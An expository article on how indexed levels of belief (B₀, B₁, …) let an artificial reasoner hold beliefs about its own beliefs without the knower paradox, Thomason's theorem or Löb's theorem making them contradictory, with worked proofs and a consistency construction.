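# Stratified Self-Reference in AI Belief Systems: How Levels of Belief Avoid Paradox

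## What does it mean to hold beliefs about one's own beliefs?

Stratified self-reference is a way of organising what an artificial reasoner may believe about its own beliefs. Each belief has a numbered level, and it can be about another belief only if that belief has a lower level. The idea comes from the theory of truth, where the logician Alfred Tarski ordered languages in a similar way so that none of them could express the sentence "this sentence is not true". The motive is much the same for belief, because a system that can form the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" will end up with contradictory beliefs under rules that look harmless.

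A forecasting system might hold three beliefs: "it will rain", "I believe it will rain", and "I believe that I believe it will rain". Only the first is about the weather. The truth of the other two depends on what the system believes, and a simple forecasting program could hold the first without either of them. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined introspection in a machine as forming beliefs about its own mental state. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) uses this definition and gives an example of why introspection is useful. A robot has a record of where three blocks are. Someone adds a fourth, striped block and tells the robot to put it on top of the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but to do that it must first notice that it has no information about that block.

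### What counts as a belief

In the simplest design, an AI system stores a list of sentences in a formal language, called its knowledge base, and believes every sentence on the list. A belief about a belief, such as "I believe it will rain", is another entry on the same list.

A system that also draws conclusions needs a wider notion of belief. Bolander treats the knowledge base as a logical theory, in which the stored sentences are axioms and a theorem prover derives further sentences from them. Suppose the robot has stored that the dotted block is on the black one, and that if one block is on another, the second is not on the first. It can then prove that the black block is not on the dotted one, even though it has not stored that fact. Bolander calls the stored facts explicit knowledge and the merely provable ones implicit. He works mostly with implicit knowledge because he wants a guarantee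 that an agent will never infer a paradox, and the prover could still reach a contradiction it has not yet derived. An engineer can also use the theory to describe a machine from outside, even if the machine doesn't contain it, and in that sense even a thermostat knows that the heat must come on when the room gets cold.

A system that assigns probabilities to sentences, rather than keeping a list of those it accepts, might give rain a probability of 0.8. One can call this a degree of belief, or set a threshold, say 0.75, and count everything above it as a belief. A belief about a belief is then a probability about a probability. For example, the system might be 90% confident that its own probability for rain will come out above 0.75, which it can reasonably be unsure of while a long computation is still running. Thresholds, however, can make a system's beliefs inconsistent. In a lottery with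 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so a system with a threshold of 0.99 believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that one of them will win. Bolander's theories do not include probabilities.

It is harder still to say what a language model believes, since nobody has a list of the sentences it accepts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a pragmatic test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. For example, a model believes it will rain to the extent that attributing this belief to it correctly predicts that it will recommend an umbrella and advise against a picnic. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), capable models are coherent enough for descriptions of their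 beliefs to predict their behaviour well, which was not necessarily true of early models. This evidence comes from single-shot decision problems, and a sceptic could accept all of it and still deny that the models believe anything. In practice, a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and it is hard to tell a changed belief from a role that the model has taken up. The logic of belief, by contrast, assumes that a system believes a definite set of sentences.

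### Operators, predicates and codes

Let r stand for "it will rain". Logicians usually write the second and third beliefs as B r and B B r. B is a belief operator, a symbol that goes in front of a sentence to form a new sentence, just as "not" does, so another B can go in front of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) credits Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* with the standard interpretation of such sentences, in which an agent believes p when p holds in every possible situation that its beliefs leave open.

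Nested sentences get their meaning by the same rule. The encyclopedia's example uses K, the operator for knowledge. Zoe can hear a hen in the yard, but she cannot see whether there is also a dog, which never barks. What she hears fits two situations, a hen with a dog and a hen alone. She knows there is a hen because there is one in both situations, but she does not know there is a dog because there is one in only the first. Since she does not know this in either situation, she also knows that she does not know it. This is written K ¬K d, where d stands for "there is a dog" and ¬ for "not".

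A belief predicate attaches to the name of a sentence, as "is long" does in "that sentence is long". In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) explained the difference between using a sentence and naming it with the example "snow is white". We use the sentence to talk about snow, but we need a name for it to talk about the sentence itself, and we can form one by putting the sentence in quotation marks. He also gave a clumsier name that identifies each letter by its place in the alphabet, so the first word is described as consisting of the 19th, 14th, 15th and 23rd letters.

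Kurt Gödel's 1931 numbering method names each sentence of a formal language with its own whole number, called its code. In a toy version, the symbol ¬ ("not") gets the number 1 and r ("it will rain") gets 2. The code of a string of symbols is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, each raised to the number of the symbol in the corresponding position. So r has the code 2² = 4, and ¬r has the code 2¹ × 3² = 18. Every number splits into primes in only one way, so one can always recover the sentence from its code. B(4) then means that the system believes the sentence with code 4, which says that it will rain. Because "B(4)" is itself a string of symbols, a slightly longer symbol table gives it a code too, and B can apply to that code in turn.

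All this machinery pays off when a variable takes the place of the name. Suppose the system wants to record that everything it believed yesterday is consistent. Write Y(x) for "I believed x yesterday" and neg(x) for the code of the negation of x, so that neg(4) = 18. Then

¬∃x (Y(x) ∧ Y(neg(x)))

means that there is no sentence x such that the system believed both x and its negation yesterday. Strictly, this excludes only head-on clashes. The full claim is that no proof from yesterday's beliefs ends in a contradiction, and a system can express that as well, since a proof is a list of sentences and can have a code of its own.

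An operator cannot express the general claim that no two of yesterday's beliefs contradicted each other. One can write ¬(Y r ∧ Y ¬r) for rain, and likewise for snow, but "Y x" is not a sentence when x is a variable that stands for a thing. If yesterday's beliefs were few and the list survives, one can join the sentences for each belief into a long conjunction. Otherwise there is only an infinite family of sentences, one for each possible belief. Halbach (2020) adds in *Modal Predicates* that one cannot negate such a family, so an operator cannot express the claim that two of yesterday's beliefs did contradict each other either. Bolander gives a more everyday example, in which two software agents, Bill and Sue, have searched the web for information about cool jazz, and a third learns that Bill has visited every site Sue has. If the third agent can conclude "Bill knows everything Sue knows",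 which also quantifies over what an agent knows, it can question Bill alone and give Sue another job.

One way to extend the operator approach is to add variables that take the place of whole sentences. Nicolai and Stern discuss this option in *A Guide to the Unified Approach to Truth, Modality, and Paradox* for sentences like "everything Mary believes is true", where belief and truth must be expressions of the same kind for one quantifier to cover both. They note that the existing semantics for such variables usually replace self-reference with an open-ended hierarchy of types.

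Most logicians have nevertheless stayed with operators, partly for technical reasons. A mechanical procedure can determine whether any sentence is a theorem of the basic operator logics, but no such procedure exists for predicate logic. Bolander thinks the strongest objection to predicates is that they are prone to inconsistency, because a predicate can apply to the sentence that contains it. *Languages with Self Reference II* argues that operators are no safer once they have the same means of self-reference. Bolander favored predicates in his thesis but had switched to operators by the time of his 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*.

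### The principles

Arguments about belief rely mostly on six principles, which the table gives in operator notation. If B is a predicate instead, the code of p replaces p after B. The sign ⊢ means "it is provable that", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure under logic | B(p → q) → (B p → B q) | Whoever believes p, and believes that p implies q, believes q |
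| Consistency | ¬B ⊥ | The system does not believe a contradiction |
| Soundness schema | B p → p, for every p | If I believe p, then p |
| Necessitation | from ⊢ p, infer ⊢ B p | Whatever is provable, the system believes |
| Positive introspection | B p → B B p | Whoever believes p believes that they believe it |
| Negative introspection | ¬B p → B ¬B p | Whoever does not believe p believes that they do not |

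The possible-situations account builds in closure. It also implies that an agent that believes a sentence believes every logically equivalent one, however long the proof that connects them, because equivalent sentences hold in exactly the same situations. Logicians call this logical omniscience. Bolander finds it unreasonable for agents in general but perhaps acceptable for implicit knowledge. Treating belief as a predicate does not require logical omniscience, since a system can have one sentence's code on its list without the code of an equivalent sentence. The lottery system violates closure because its thousand beliefs together imply that no ticket wins, which it does not believe.

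The soundness schema holds for knowledge, because nobody can know a falsehood, but not for belief. Hintikka, among others, took this to be the difference between the two. The schema still matters for belief because a system that makes mistakes can accept it, holding for each p that if it believes p then p. This is roughly what it means to trust one's own reasoning. If the schema is among the system's axioms, then by necessitation the system believes every instance of it.

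Introspection has met more objections. Hintikka accepted the positive principle, but Wolfgang Lenzen objected to it for belief, and Timothy Williamson argued against its counterpart for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. The negative principle is more controversial because it requires a complete overview of one's own information. How demanding this is depends on what counts as a belief. A system that believes only what is on a short list can check the list. But a system that believes whatever it can prove in predicate logic would have to recognise that no proof of p exists, and its prover may search for one forever. Computer scientists often assume both principles anyway, together with closure and consistency, when they model idealised agents.

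### Tarski's hierarchy and the index on B

Tarski wanted a definition of truth from which every sentence of the form "X is true if, and only if, p" would follow, where X is a name of the sentence p. He showed that a language is inconsistent if it has names for its own sentences, all of these equivalences for them, and ordinary logic. He was unwilling to give up the logic, so he gave up the idea that a language could contain a word "true" that applies to its own sentences.

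Tarski distinguished the object language, which is under discussion, from the metalanguage, in which the discussion takes place. The metalanguage contains everything in the object language, a name for each object-language sentence, and the word "true", which applies only to sentences of the object language. The terms are relative, since anyone who wants to discuss truth in the metalanguage needs a further metalanguage above it. In this way, Tarski wrote, "we arrive at a whole hierarchy of languages".

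The same can be done with belief. The base language has sentences about the weather and no belief symbols. The symbol B₀ applies only to those sentences, B₁ applies to those and to sentences containing B₀, and so on. In general, Bₙ applies only to sentences whose belief symbols all have an index below n. The forecasting system's three beliefs become r, B₀ r and B₁ B₀ r. Saying that the system holds each belief adds one more symbol, giving B₀ r, B₁ B₀ r and B₂ B₁ B₀ r. The string B₀ B₀ r is ungrammatical rather than false, because B₀ cannot apply to a sentence that already contains B₀.

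These principles have to be restated for a stratified system. Positive introspection, B p → B B p, has no direct translation. The closest version is B₀ r → B₁ B₀ r, where the new belief is one level above the belief it refers to. The soundness schema can be kept when it refers to a lower level, as in B₁(B₀ r → r), which means that the system believes at level 1 that if it believes at level 0 that it will rain, then it will rain. A stratified system can refer to its own beliefs only in this way, from a higher level to a lower one.

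Belief is only partly analogous to truth. Tarski's equivalences determine which sentences are true, so any two adequate definitions of truth agree on every sentence. They have no counterpart for belief, since a system can believe that it is raining (B₀ r) on a dry day. Stratified belief takes only a rule of grammar from Tarski, and what the system believes at each level must still come from its knowledge base or its prover. The rule matters much more for predicates than for operators. An operator always applies to a sentence shorter than the one it forms, so it can't apply to the whole sentence it appears in. A predicate applies to a sentence's code, which can stand for any sentence, including the one containing the predicate, unless a rule excludes it.

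### Index, nesting and effort

In this literature, "level" sometimes also means the depth of nesting, the number of belief symbols stacked inside one another. B B r has depth two and no index, while B₅ r has index 5 and depth one. In a stratified language, the indices have to fall at every step inward, so a sentence that begins with Bₙ can have a depth of at most n + 1.

The other use is easier to confuse with stratification because the notation is identical. Lakemeyer and Levesque (2026), in *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds*, also write B₀, B₁, B₂, but their index measures how much reasoning went into a belief, so "effort level" is a better name for it. Suppose an agent has stored the facts that it will rain if the wind is westerly and that it will rain if the wind is not westerly. At effort level 0, it believes both facts but not that it will rain.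 After one round of combining stored facts, at effort level 1, it believes that it will rain. The agent keeps all its beliefs from one effort level to the next.

A single formula can have all three features. In Lakemeyer and Levesque's example, B₁(p ∧ ¬B₀ p), the agent believes, after one round of reasoning, that p is true and that it did not believe p without that round. The outer index is 1, the depth is two, and the effort is one round. The formula is also grammatical under stratification, but with a different meaning. B₁ B₄ p is ungrammatical under stratification because it refers to a higher level from a lower one, but it is a sentence of Lakemeyer and Levesque's logic. So is Bₖ p → Bₖ Bₖ p, which is a law of that logic. Their agent can think about the results of more reasoning than it has done, but it cannot foresee them. If it does not believe p at effort level k, it has no belief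 at that level about whether one more round would change its mind.

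## How does unrestricted self-reference make beliefs contradictory?

The contradictions start from a diagonal sentence, which is one provably equivalent to a statement about its own code. English forms such sentences with the words "this sentence". Logical languages usually have no such words, but a language with codes for its sentences and a little arithmetic can do without them. The result that guarantees this is the diagonal lemma. Let γ(x) be any formula with a gap x for a number, such as "the agent does not know the sentence with code x", and write ⌜β⌝ for the code of a sentence β. The lemma states that for every such γ there is a sentence β with

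⊢ β ↔ γ(⌜β⌝)

### Building a diagonal sentence

The method is to replace the variable in a formula with the formula's own code. Let d be the function that takes the formula's code and returns the code of the resulting sentence. If K is a knowledge predicate and the formula ¬K(x) has the code 50, then d(50) is the code of the sentence ¬K(50). (Real codes are much larger.) Computing d takes only mechanical symbol manipulation, so even Robinson arithmetic, which is too weak to prove that x + y always equals y + x, can prove the value of d(n) for any particular number n.

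Now take the formula ¬K(d(x)) and suppose that its code is 90. Putting 90 in the gap gives the sentence ¬K(d(90)). Call it κ. It means that the agent does not know the sentence with code d(90). But d(90) is the code of whatever results from putting 90 in the gap of formula 90, and what results is κ. So arithmetic proves that d(90) = ⌜κ⌝, and therefore also proves

κ ↔ ¬K(⌜κ⌝)

So κ amounts to "the agent does not know this sentence". The same steps work for any other formula in place of ¬K(x), and Bolander gives the general proof.

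The philosopher W. V. Quine used a similar trick in English for truth. Adapted to knowledge, it gives the sentence: "yields an unknown sentence after its own quotation" yields an unknown sentence after its own quotation. This sentence contains instructions for writing a string of words, and anyone who follows them writes the same sentence.

### The knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague used a sentence of this kind in 1960 to derive a contradiction about knowledge. They found it while studying the surprise examination, a puzzle in which a teacher tells pupils that they will have a test on a day they cannot predict. In 1963 Montague proved a more general theorem that needs only two assumptions about K: the soundness schema (what the agent knows is true) and necessitation (the agent knows whatever is provable).

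| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | κ ↔ ¬K(⌜κ⌝) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | K(⌜κ⌝) → κ | soundness schema |
| 3 | K(⌜κ⌝) → ¬K(⌜κ⌝) | from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬K(⌜κ⌝) | from 3 |
| 5 | κ | from 1 and 4 |
| 6 | K(⌜κ⌝) | from 5 by necessitation |
| 7 | ⊥ | from 4 and 6 |

The argument is consistent through line 5, which shows only that κ is true and the agent does not know it. Bolander points out that a different agent could know κ without contradiction, since κ is only about the first agent. The contradiction arises at line 6 because the first agent can also follow the argument and so comes to know κ.

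Montague's proof does not use closure under logic or introspection, so lacking them is not enough for an agent with limited powers of inference to avoid the contradiction. The proof is also close to Tarski's. A truth predicate that satisfies all of Tarski's equivalences satisfies both of Montague's assumptions, since one half of each equivalence is the soundness schema and the other half yields necessitation. Montague needed the second half only as a rule for provable sentences. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* notes that the results on knowledge and necessity generalise Tarski's theorem in this sense.

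Line 6 is open to objection because the proof of κ uses line 2, so necessitation requires the agent to know an instance of the soundness schema as well as facts of arithmetic. If the rule covered only theorems of arithmetic, the argument would stop at line 5. But Kaplan and Montague's 1960 version did not use necessitation. They assumed that the agent knows the instance at line 2 and knows whatever follows from what it knows, which also gives line 6. Someone who restricts necessitation therefore also has to explain why an agent should not know that its own knowledge is true.

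It is tempting to dismiss κ as a logician's curiosity that no working robot would ever form. Bolander answers with an example in which nobody intends any self-reference. The robot with the striped block has to notice that it has no information about that block. Suppose it records this as the following sentence, σ:

∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬K(x))

Here About(x, striped) means that the word "striped" occurs in the sentence with code x. Suppose the robot knows σ. By the soundness schema, σ is true, so the robot knows no sentence in which "striped" occurs. But "striped" occurs in σ, so the robot does not know σ. Deriving this contradiction requires neither the diagonal lemma nor necessitation. Bolander repairs the example by defining "about" differently, but a designer would have to notice the problem before making that repair.

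### Belief, which need not be true

Because beliefs can be false, the knower paradox does not apply to them directly. Richmond Thomason proved a similar result in 1980 for agents that believe the soundness schema about themselves. To keep the formulas short, B p stands for B(⌜p⌝) from here on. Thomason's agent believes the axioms of a weak arithmetic such as Robinson's. It also meets four conditions, which *Languages with Self Reference II* lists as follows:

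- B p → B B p (positive introspection)
- B(B p → p), for every p (the agent believes the soundness schema)
- B p, for every logically valid p
- B(p → q) → (B p → B q) (closure)

Such an agent believes every sentence. To see why, let δ be the diagonal sentence "I do not believe this sentence". The agent believes δ ↔ ¬B δ, because this follows from arithmetic, and it also believes B δ → δ. Together these imply ¬B δ, as in lines 1 to 4 of the knower paradox, so the agent believes ¬B δ. By the equivalence, it also believes δ, and positive introspection then makes it believe B δ, which contradicts ¬B δ. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so by closure the agent believes every sentence.

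Montague's theorem shows that the theory of the knower is inconsistent, whereas Thomason's shows only that the believer's beliefs are. A theory with the four conditions can consistently describe an agent that believes everything. It becomes inconsistent when we add the consistency principle, ¬B⊥, which says that the agent does not believe a contradiction.

Thomason's theorem assumes closure, meaning that an agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs, which few actual reasoners do. Cross (2001), in *A Theorem Concerning Syntactical Treatments Of Nonidealized Belief*, announced a similar impossibility result that does not assume closure or any other idealisation. Cross later attached a correction to the abstract, which reports technical mistakes in the formulation of Lemmas 1 to 4 and Theorem 2 and refers readers to an erratum, so the theorem as printed is not safe to rely on without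 that erratum. Closure holds by definition for an agent's implicit beliefs, so Thomason's theorem applies to them if the agent meets the other conditions.

Thomason's proof uses the soundness schema only once, for δ. But Löb's theorem rules out escaping the problem by making an exception for peculiar sentences like δ while still trusting beliefs about ordinary matters, at least for agents that know enough about their own reasoning.

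### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved his theorem in 1955, answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. Applied to belief, the theorem means that an agent that believes B p → p for any sentence p must also believe p. *Languages with Self Reference II* shows how odd this is with an example adapted from Robert Moore. An agent could have good grounds for thinking "if I believe I have an elder brother, then I have one", perhaps because it trusts what it has learned about its family. This seems reasonable even for an agent with no elder brother, but by Löb's theorem that agent would have to believe it has one.

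Let p be "I have an elder brother". The proof uses the diagonal sentence λ, "if I believe this sentence, then I have an elder brother".

| Line | Sentence | Assumption used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ ↔ (B λ → p) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | B λ → B(B λ → p) | necessitation and closure, from 1 |
| 3 | B(B λ → p) → (B B λ → B p) | closure |
| 4 | B λ → B B λ | positive introspection |
| 5 | B λ → B p | logic, from 2, 3 and 4 |
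| 6 | B(B λ → B p) | necessitation, from 5 |
| 7 | B(B p → p) | the agent trusts itself about p |
| 8 | B(B λ → p) | closure, from 6 and 7 |
| 9 | B λ | necessitation and closure, from 1 and 8 |
| 10 | B p | logic, from 5 and 9 |

The agent has concluded that it has an elder brother only from trusting its own beliefs on the subject. If it also trusts itself about the sentence "I have no elder brother", the same ten-line proof leads it to believe that too, so its beliefs are contradictory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives a twelve-line version of the proof and identifies the same ingredients: the sentence λ, closure, positive introspection and necessitation.

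Löb's proof requires less trust from the agent than Thomason's, but more self-knowledge. Line 6 requires the agent to believe line 5, which rests on closure and positive introspection. The agent must therefore believe these principles, whereas in Thomason's proof they only have to be true of the agent. However, Löb's proof needs the soundness schema to hold for only one sentence, which can be about anything.

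If p is a contradiction, line 7 becomes B(B ⊥ → ⊥). "If I believe a contradiction, then a contradiction is true" is equivalent to "I do not believe a contradiction", so an agent that believes "my beliefs are consistent" has everything that the proof requires. Line 10 then becomes B ⊥, which means that the agent believes a contradiction. This is the counterpart for belief of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The agent's beliefs may well be consistent, and an outside observer may know this, as long as the agent does not believe that they are consistent.

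Ahrenbach applies this to KD45, the most common logic of belief, which includes the consistency principle ¬B ⊥ as an axiom. By necessitation, the agent believes this axiom. Löb's theorem then gives B ⊥, which contradicts the axiom. So KD45 becomes inconsistent once it contains sentences like λ.

The same theorem also prevents the agent from recognizing its own ignorance without contradicting itself. Suppose it believes that it does not believe q. Then it also believes B q → q, because an implication with a false "if" part is true. By Löb's theorem it believes q, and by positive introspection it believes that it believes q, which contradicts its original belief. *Languages with Self Reference II* derives this result for any belief predicate that behaves like provability. The result holds for any q, whether "0 = 1" or a claim about a striped block. An agent that meets Löb's conditions therefore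 ends up with contradictory beliefs even if it was correct that it did not believe q. Negative introspection requires such a belief for each thing the agent does not believe, so among these agents, only one that already believes everything can satisfy it.

Dropping some of these conditions does not make perfect self-knowledge possible either. Suppose an agent's beliefs are the theorems of some theory. Suppose also that when the agent believes a sentence, it believes that it does, and when it does not believe a sentence, it believes that it does not. *Languages with Self Reference II* applies these assumptions to δ. If the agent believes δ, it believes that it believes δ, but δ implies that it does not. If the agent does not believe δ, it believes that it does not, and from that it infers δ. Its beliefs are contradictory in both cases, and the argument does not use the soundness schema.

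Donald Perlis thinks the trouble comes from treating a process that takes place in steps as if it happened all at once. An agent with just two beliefs may notice that it has only two, but adding this observation to its beliefs gives it three, which makes the observation false. Any belief an agent adopts about its whole belief set becomes part of that set, and may make its own description of the set false.

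### Which systems have the problem?

The usual logics with a belief operator are consistent, which can be proved by deleting every B from the six principles in the previous section. Each principle then becomes trivially correct. For example, positive introspection becomes p → p, necessitation becomes "from p, infer p", and consistency becomes "not a contradiction". So no proof from the original principles can end in a contradiction. The same deletion shows why these logics have no diagonal sentences. If the logic could prove δ ↔ ¬B δ for some δ, deleting the B's would turn this into a proof that a sentence is equivalent to its own negation.

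Many philosophers concluded that we should treat knowledge, belief and necessity as operators rather than predicates. Grim (1993) called this "the current wisdom" in *Operators in the paradox of the knower*.

Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, objected that the comparison between predicate and operator theories is unfair, because only the predicate theories have self-reference and so only they run into paradoxes. *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988) replaced the remedies proposed in 1986 but kept this objection, and proved two theorems about what happens when operator theories have self-reference too.

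One of these adds an operator Sub that performs substitutions. Sub(A, C, P) is equivalent to the sentence that results from replacing every occurrence of P in A, except the last, with C. Let N be the sentence ¬Sub(P, P, P). Carrying out the substitution in Sub(N, N, P) gives ¬Sub(N, N, P), so Sub(N, N, P) is equivalent to its own negation. The proof is correct, but it is weak evidence against belief operators because it doesn't use any. A defender of belief operators can reply that Sub is inconsistent on its own.

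The other theorem is harder to dismiss. It starts with a predicate True that applies to codes and obeys a restricted version of Tarski's equivalences, which keeps truth and substitution consistent together. Perlis then adds a knowledge operator K that satisfies the soundness schema, closure and necessitation. The truth part and the knowledge part are each consistent alone, but the combined language contains a sentence ρ that is equivalent to ¬K True(⌜ρ⌝), "it is not known that this sentence is true". The restricted equivalences still give True(⌜ρ⌝) ↔ ρ, so by necessitation and closure, knowing that ρ is true is equivalent to knowing ρ. Hence ρ ↔ ¬K ρ, and the knower paradox follows as before.

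A designer might well want to combine operators with a truth predicate. Operators alone cannot express "Bill knows everything Sue knows", and a natural way to express it is to add a truth predicate and write "for every x, if Sue knows that x is true, then Bill knows that x is true". But "knows that … is true" then functions as a predicate of codes. So the operator approach is safe only if it gives up the general statements that made predicates attractive.

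Thomason thought the result for belief also threatened representational theories of the human mind, such as Jerry Fodor's. On these theories, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence-like representation in the head. *Namely-Riders* reports Thomason's conclusion that a fully worked-out theory of this kind would have to be inconsistent. It also quotes Nicholas Asher and Hans Kamp, who called the result "a stern warning" to "happy-go-lucky representationalists". Replacing sentences with abstract propositions as the objects of belief does not avoid the result if the propositions have parts arranged like those of a sentence, because they can then have codes too, and the diagonal construction still works. This objection does not apply to the possible-situations account, which treats a proposition as a set of situations, with no sentence-like structure to encode. But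 the theorem is strictly about ideal believers, and a representationalist can deny that any human meets Thomason's four conditions.

Ahrenbach argues that the standard operator logics are unsuitable for any human-like agent, mainly because people can reason about self-referential sentences and advanced artificial agents will be able to as well. Ahrenbach also argues that defenders of the standard logics cannot simply exclude self-referential sentences, because they often add some themselves in the form of common knowledge. The proposed replacements weaken introspection but keep the soundness schema and necessitation for knowledge, which are enough to produce the knower paradox.

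A group has common knowledge of p if everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. Writing C p for this and E for "everyone in the group knows that", the logics include the principle

C p ↔ (p ∧ E C p)

Ahrenbach reads this as "p, and everybody knows this sentence". It looks self-referential because C p appears on both sides, but it differs importantly from the Löb sentence.

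On the possible-situations account, each sentence corresponds to the set of situations in which it is true, and C p is a solution X to the equation X = (p ∧ E X). The right-hand side is positive in X, which means that when X holds in more situations, the right-hand side holds in at least as many. An equation of this kind always has a solution. Starting with the set of all situations and repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives p, then "p and everyone knows p", and so on. Each set is no larger than the one before, and the limit is common knowledge.

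The Löb sentence would have to solve X = (B X → p). X appears in the "if" part of an implication, so when X holds in more situations, the right-hand side never holds in more. Such an equation may have no solution. The smallest example is a model with one situation, which the agent considers possible and in which p is false. B X is then true exactly when X is, so the equation reduces to "X is true if and only if X is false". In the same model, the equation for common knowledge has a solution, in which C p is false.

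A logic can therefore contain common knowledge without containing λ or δ, so this part of Ahrenbach's argument fails. The point about self-referential reasoning still stands, but its importance depends on the agent. A robot whose beliefs are a fixed set of operator sentences about blocks cannot form a diagonal sentence. A program that stores its beliefs as text and can edit text can already name its sentences and substitute one expression for another. If it also has a predicate for what it believes, and that predicate can apply to any sentence, it can form δ.

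## How do levels block the contradiction, and why is looking down a level held to be safe?

A program that can form δ can still have consistent beliefs about its beliefs. It has to replace its one belief predicate with a series, B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on, and limit what the principles for each predicate cover.

### The typed theory

Let L₀ be a language with no belief symbols. It has words for rain and blocks, and enough arithmetic to handle codes. L₁ adds the predicate B₀, L₂ adds B₁, and in general Lₙ contains the predicates B₀ to Bₙ₋₁. All these languages use the same system of codes.

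The agent's theories grow along with the languages. T₀ is its knowledge base in L₀, which consists of arithmetic and stored facts about the world. Tₙ₊₁ contains everything in Tₙ and adds four principles for Bₙ, in which p and q stand for any sentences of Lₙ:

| Principle | What Tₙ₊₁ contains |
|---|---|
| Necessitation | Bₙ p, for every p that Tₙ proves |
| Closure | Bₙ(p → q) → (Bₙ p → Bₙ q) |
| Soundness schema | Bₙ p → p |
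| Range | Bₙ(x) holds only if x is the code of a sentence of Lₙ |

On the intended reading, the agent believes p at level n when Tₙ proves p. Consistency doesn't need a separate axiom, because Bₙ ⊥ → ⊥ is an instance of the soundness schema.

The range principle plays the same role as the grammatical restriction on stratified operators. B₀(90) is well formed whatever sentence has the code 90, but if that sentence contains B₀, the range principle makes B₀(90) false.

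### The knower's proof again

The diagonal lemma still works, so there is a sentence κ with

κ ↔ ¬Bₙ κ

The sentence κ amounts to "I do not believe this sentence at level n". Because κ contains Bₙ, it belongs to Lₙ₊₁ but not to Lₙ. Line 1 of the knower's proof is the equivalence between κ and ¬Bₙ κ, which arithmetic proves as before. Line 2 would be Bₙ κ → κ, but the soundness schema for Bₙ covers only sentences of Lₙ, so the proof stops. Thomason's proof stops too, because it needs the agent to believe the same implication for δ.

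κ turns out to be true, for a rather dull reason. Arithmetic can check that κ contains Bₙ, and by the range principle the agent then does not believe κ at level n. Tₙ₊₁ therefore proves ¬Bₙ κ, and with it κ. So the agent believes κ at level n + 1, and Tₙ₊₂ proves Bₙ₊₁ κ. In the original paradox, this was the step that produced the contradiction. Here ¬Bₙ κ and Bₙ₊₁ κ are about different predicates, and both are true. The agent can go on to form "I do not believe this sentence at level n + 1", which it will believe at level n + 2.

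Arithmetic provides a way around the missing line 2. Because proofs have codes, it can define "T₀ proves x" without using any belief symbol. Gödel's sentence g, "T₀ does not prove this sentence", therefore belongs to L₀, and the soundness schema for B₀ covers it. If T₁ also contains the information that B₀ holds of exactly the theorems of T₀, lines 1 to 5 go through, and T₁ proves both g and ¬B₀ g. Line 6 would require B₀ g, but necessitation for B₀ applies only to what T₀ proves, and the proof of g is in T₁. The agent gets B₁ g instead. If necessitation let B₀ cover every L₀ sentence that any of the theories proved, this agent would be inconsistent. The levels therefore have to restrict necessitation as well as the soundness schema.

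The robot that has no information about a striped block is also out of trouble. Its sentence σ becomes

∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬B₀(x))

In this example, B₀ has to cover only stored facts, because T₀ also proves trivial truths such as "the striped block is on the floor or it is not". σ still contains the word "striped", but the robot holds σ at level 1, so σ is no longer a counterexample to itself.

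### Building from the bottom

So far, we have seen only that particular proofs of a contradiction fail. We can show that every such proof fails by describing a situation in which every axiom of every Tₙ is true, because a valid proof never leads from truths to a contradiction.

Suppose that everything in T₀ is true. Then all its theorems are true, and they form a definite set. Interpret B₀ as applying to exactly the codes in that set. Every sentence of L₁ now has a truth value. For example, "I believe at level 0 that it will rain" is true if T₀ proves that it will rain, and false otherwise. The four principles for B₀ all come out true:

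- Necessitation holds because B₀ applies to every theorem of T₀.
- Closure holds because if T₀ proves both p → q and p, it also proves q.
- The soundness schema holds because T₀ proves only truths.
- The range principle holds because T₀ proves only sentences of L₀.

So T₁ is true, and so are all its theorems. If B₁ is interpreted as the set of these theorems, the same four checks show that T₂ is true. Repeating the argument shows that every Tₙ is true, so no Tₙ proves a contradiction. The theory that combines all the levels is also consistent, because any proof uses finitely many axioms and therefore fits inside some Tₙ.

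Downward reference is held to be safe because what B₀ applies to is already fixed when the agent forms a sentence about B₀, and no conclusion at level 1 can change that. Perlis's agent with just two beliefs had a problem because noticing that it had two gave it a third. A stratified agent adds that observation at level 1 and still has two beliefs at level 0.

The argument assumes only that T₀ is true in some possible situation, which need not be the actual one. A robot that wrongly stores "it is raining" has a base theory that would be true if it were raining, and the construction works for that situation. The argument therefore establishes only consistency. A stratified agent can still be wrong at every level, and the soundness schema even makes it endorse its mistake, because T₁ proves "I believe at level 0 that it is raining, and if I believe that, it is".

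Stratified positive introspection, Bₙ p → Bₙ₊₁ Bₙ p, is true because of necessitation. To make negative introspection, ¬Bₙ p → Bₙ₊₁ ¬Bₙ p, true as well, a designer would have to add ¬Bₙ p to Tₙ₊₁ for every p in Lₙ that Tₙ does not prove. These additions are true, so they cannot cause a contradiction. But no mechanical procedure can list them, because none can list the sentences that a consistent theory with this much arithmetic fails to prove. A stratified agent could therefore have complete knowledge of its own beliefs without the contradiction that arises for an agent with a single belief predicate, but no machine could compute that knowledge.

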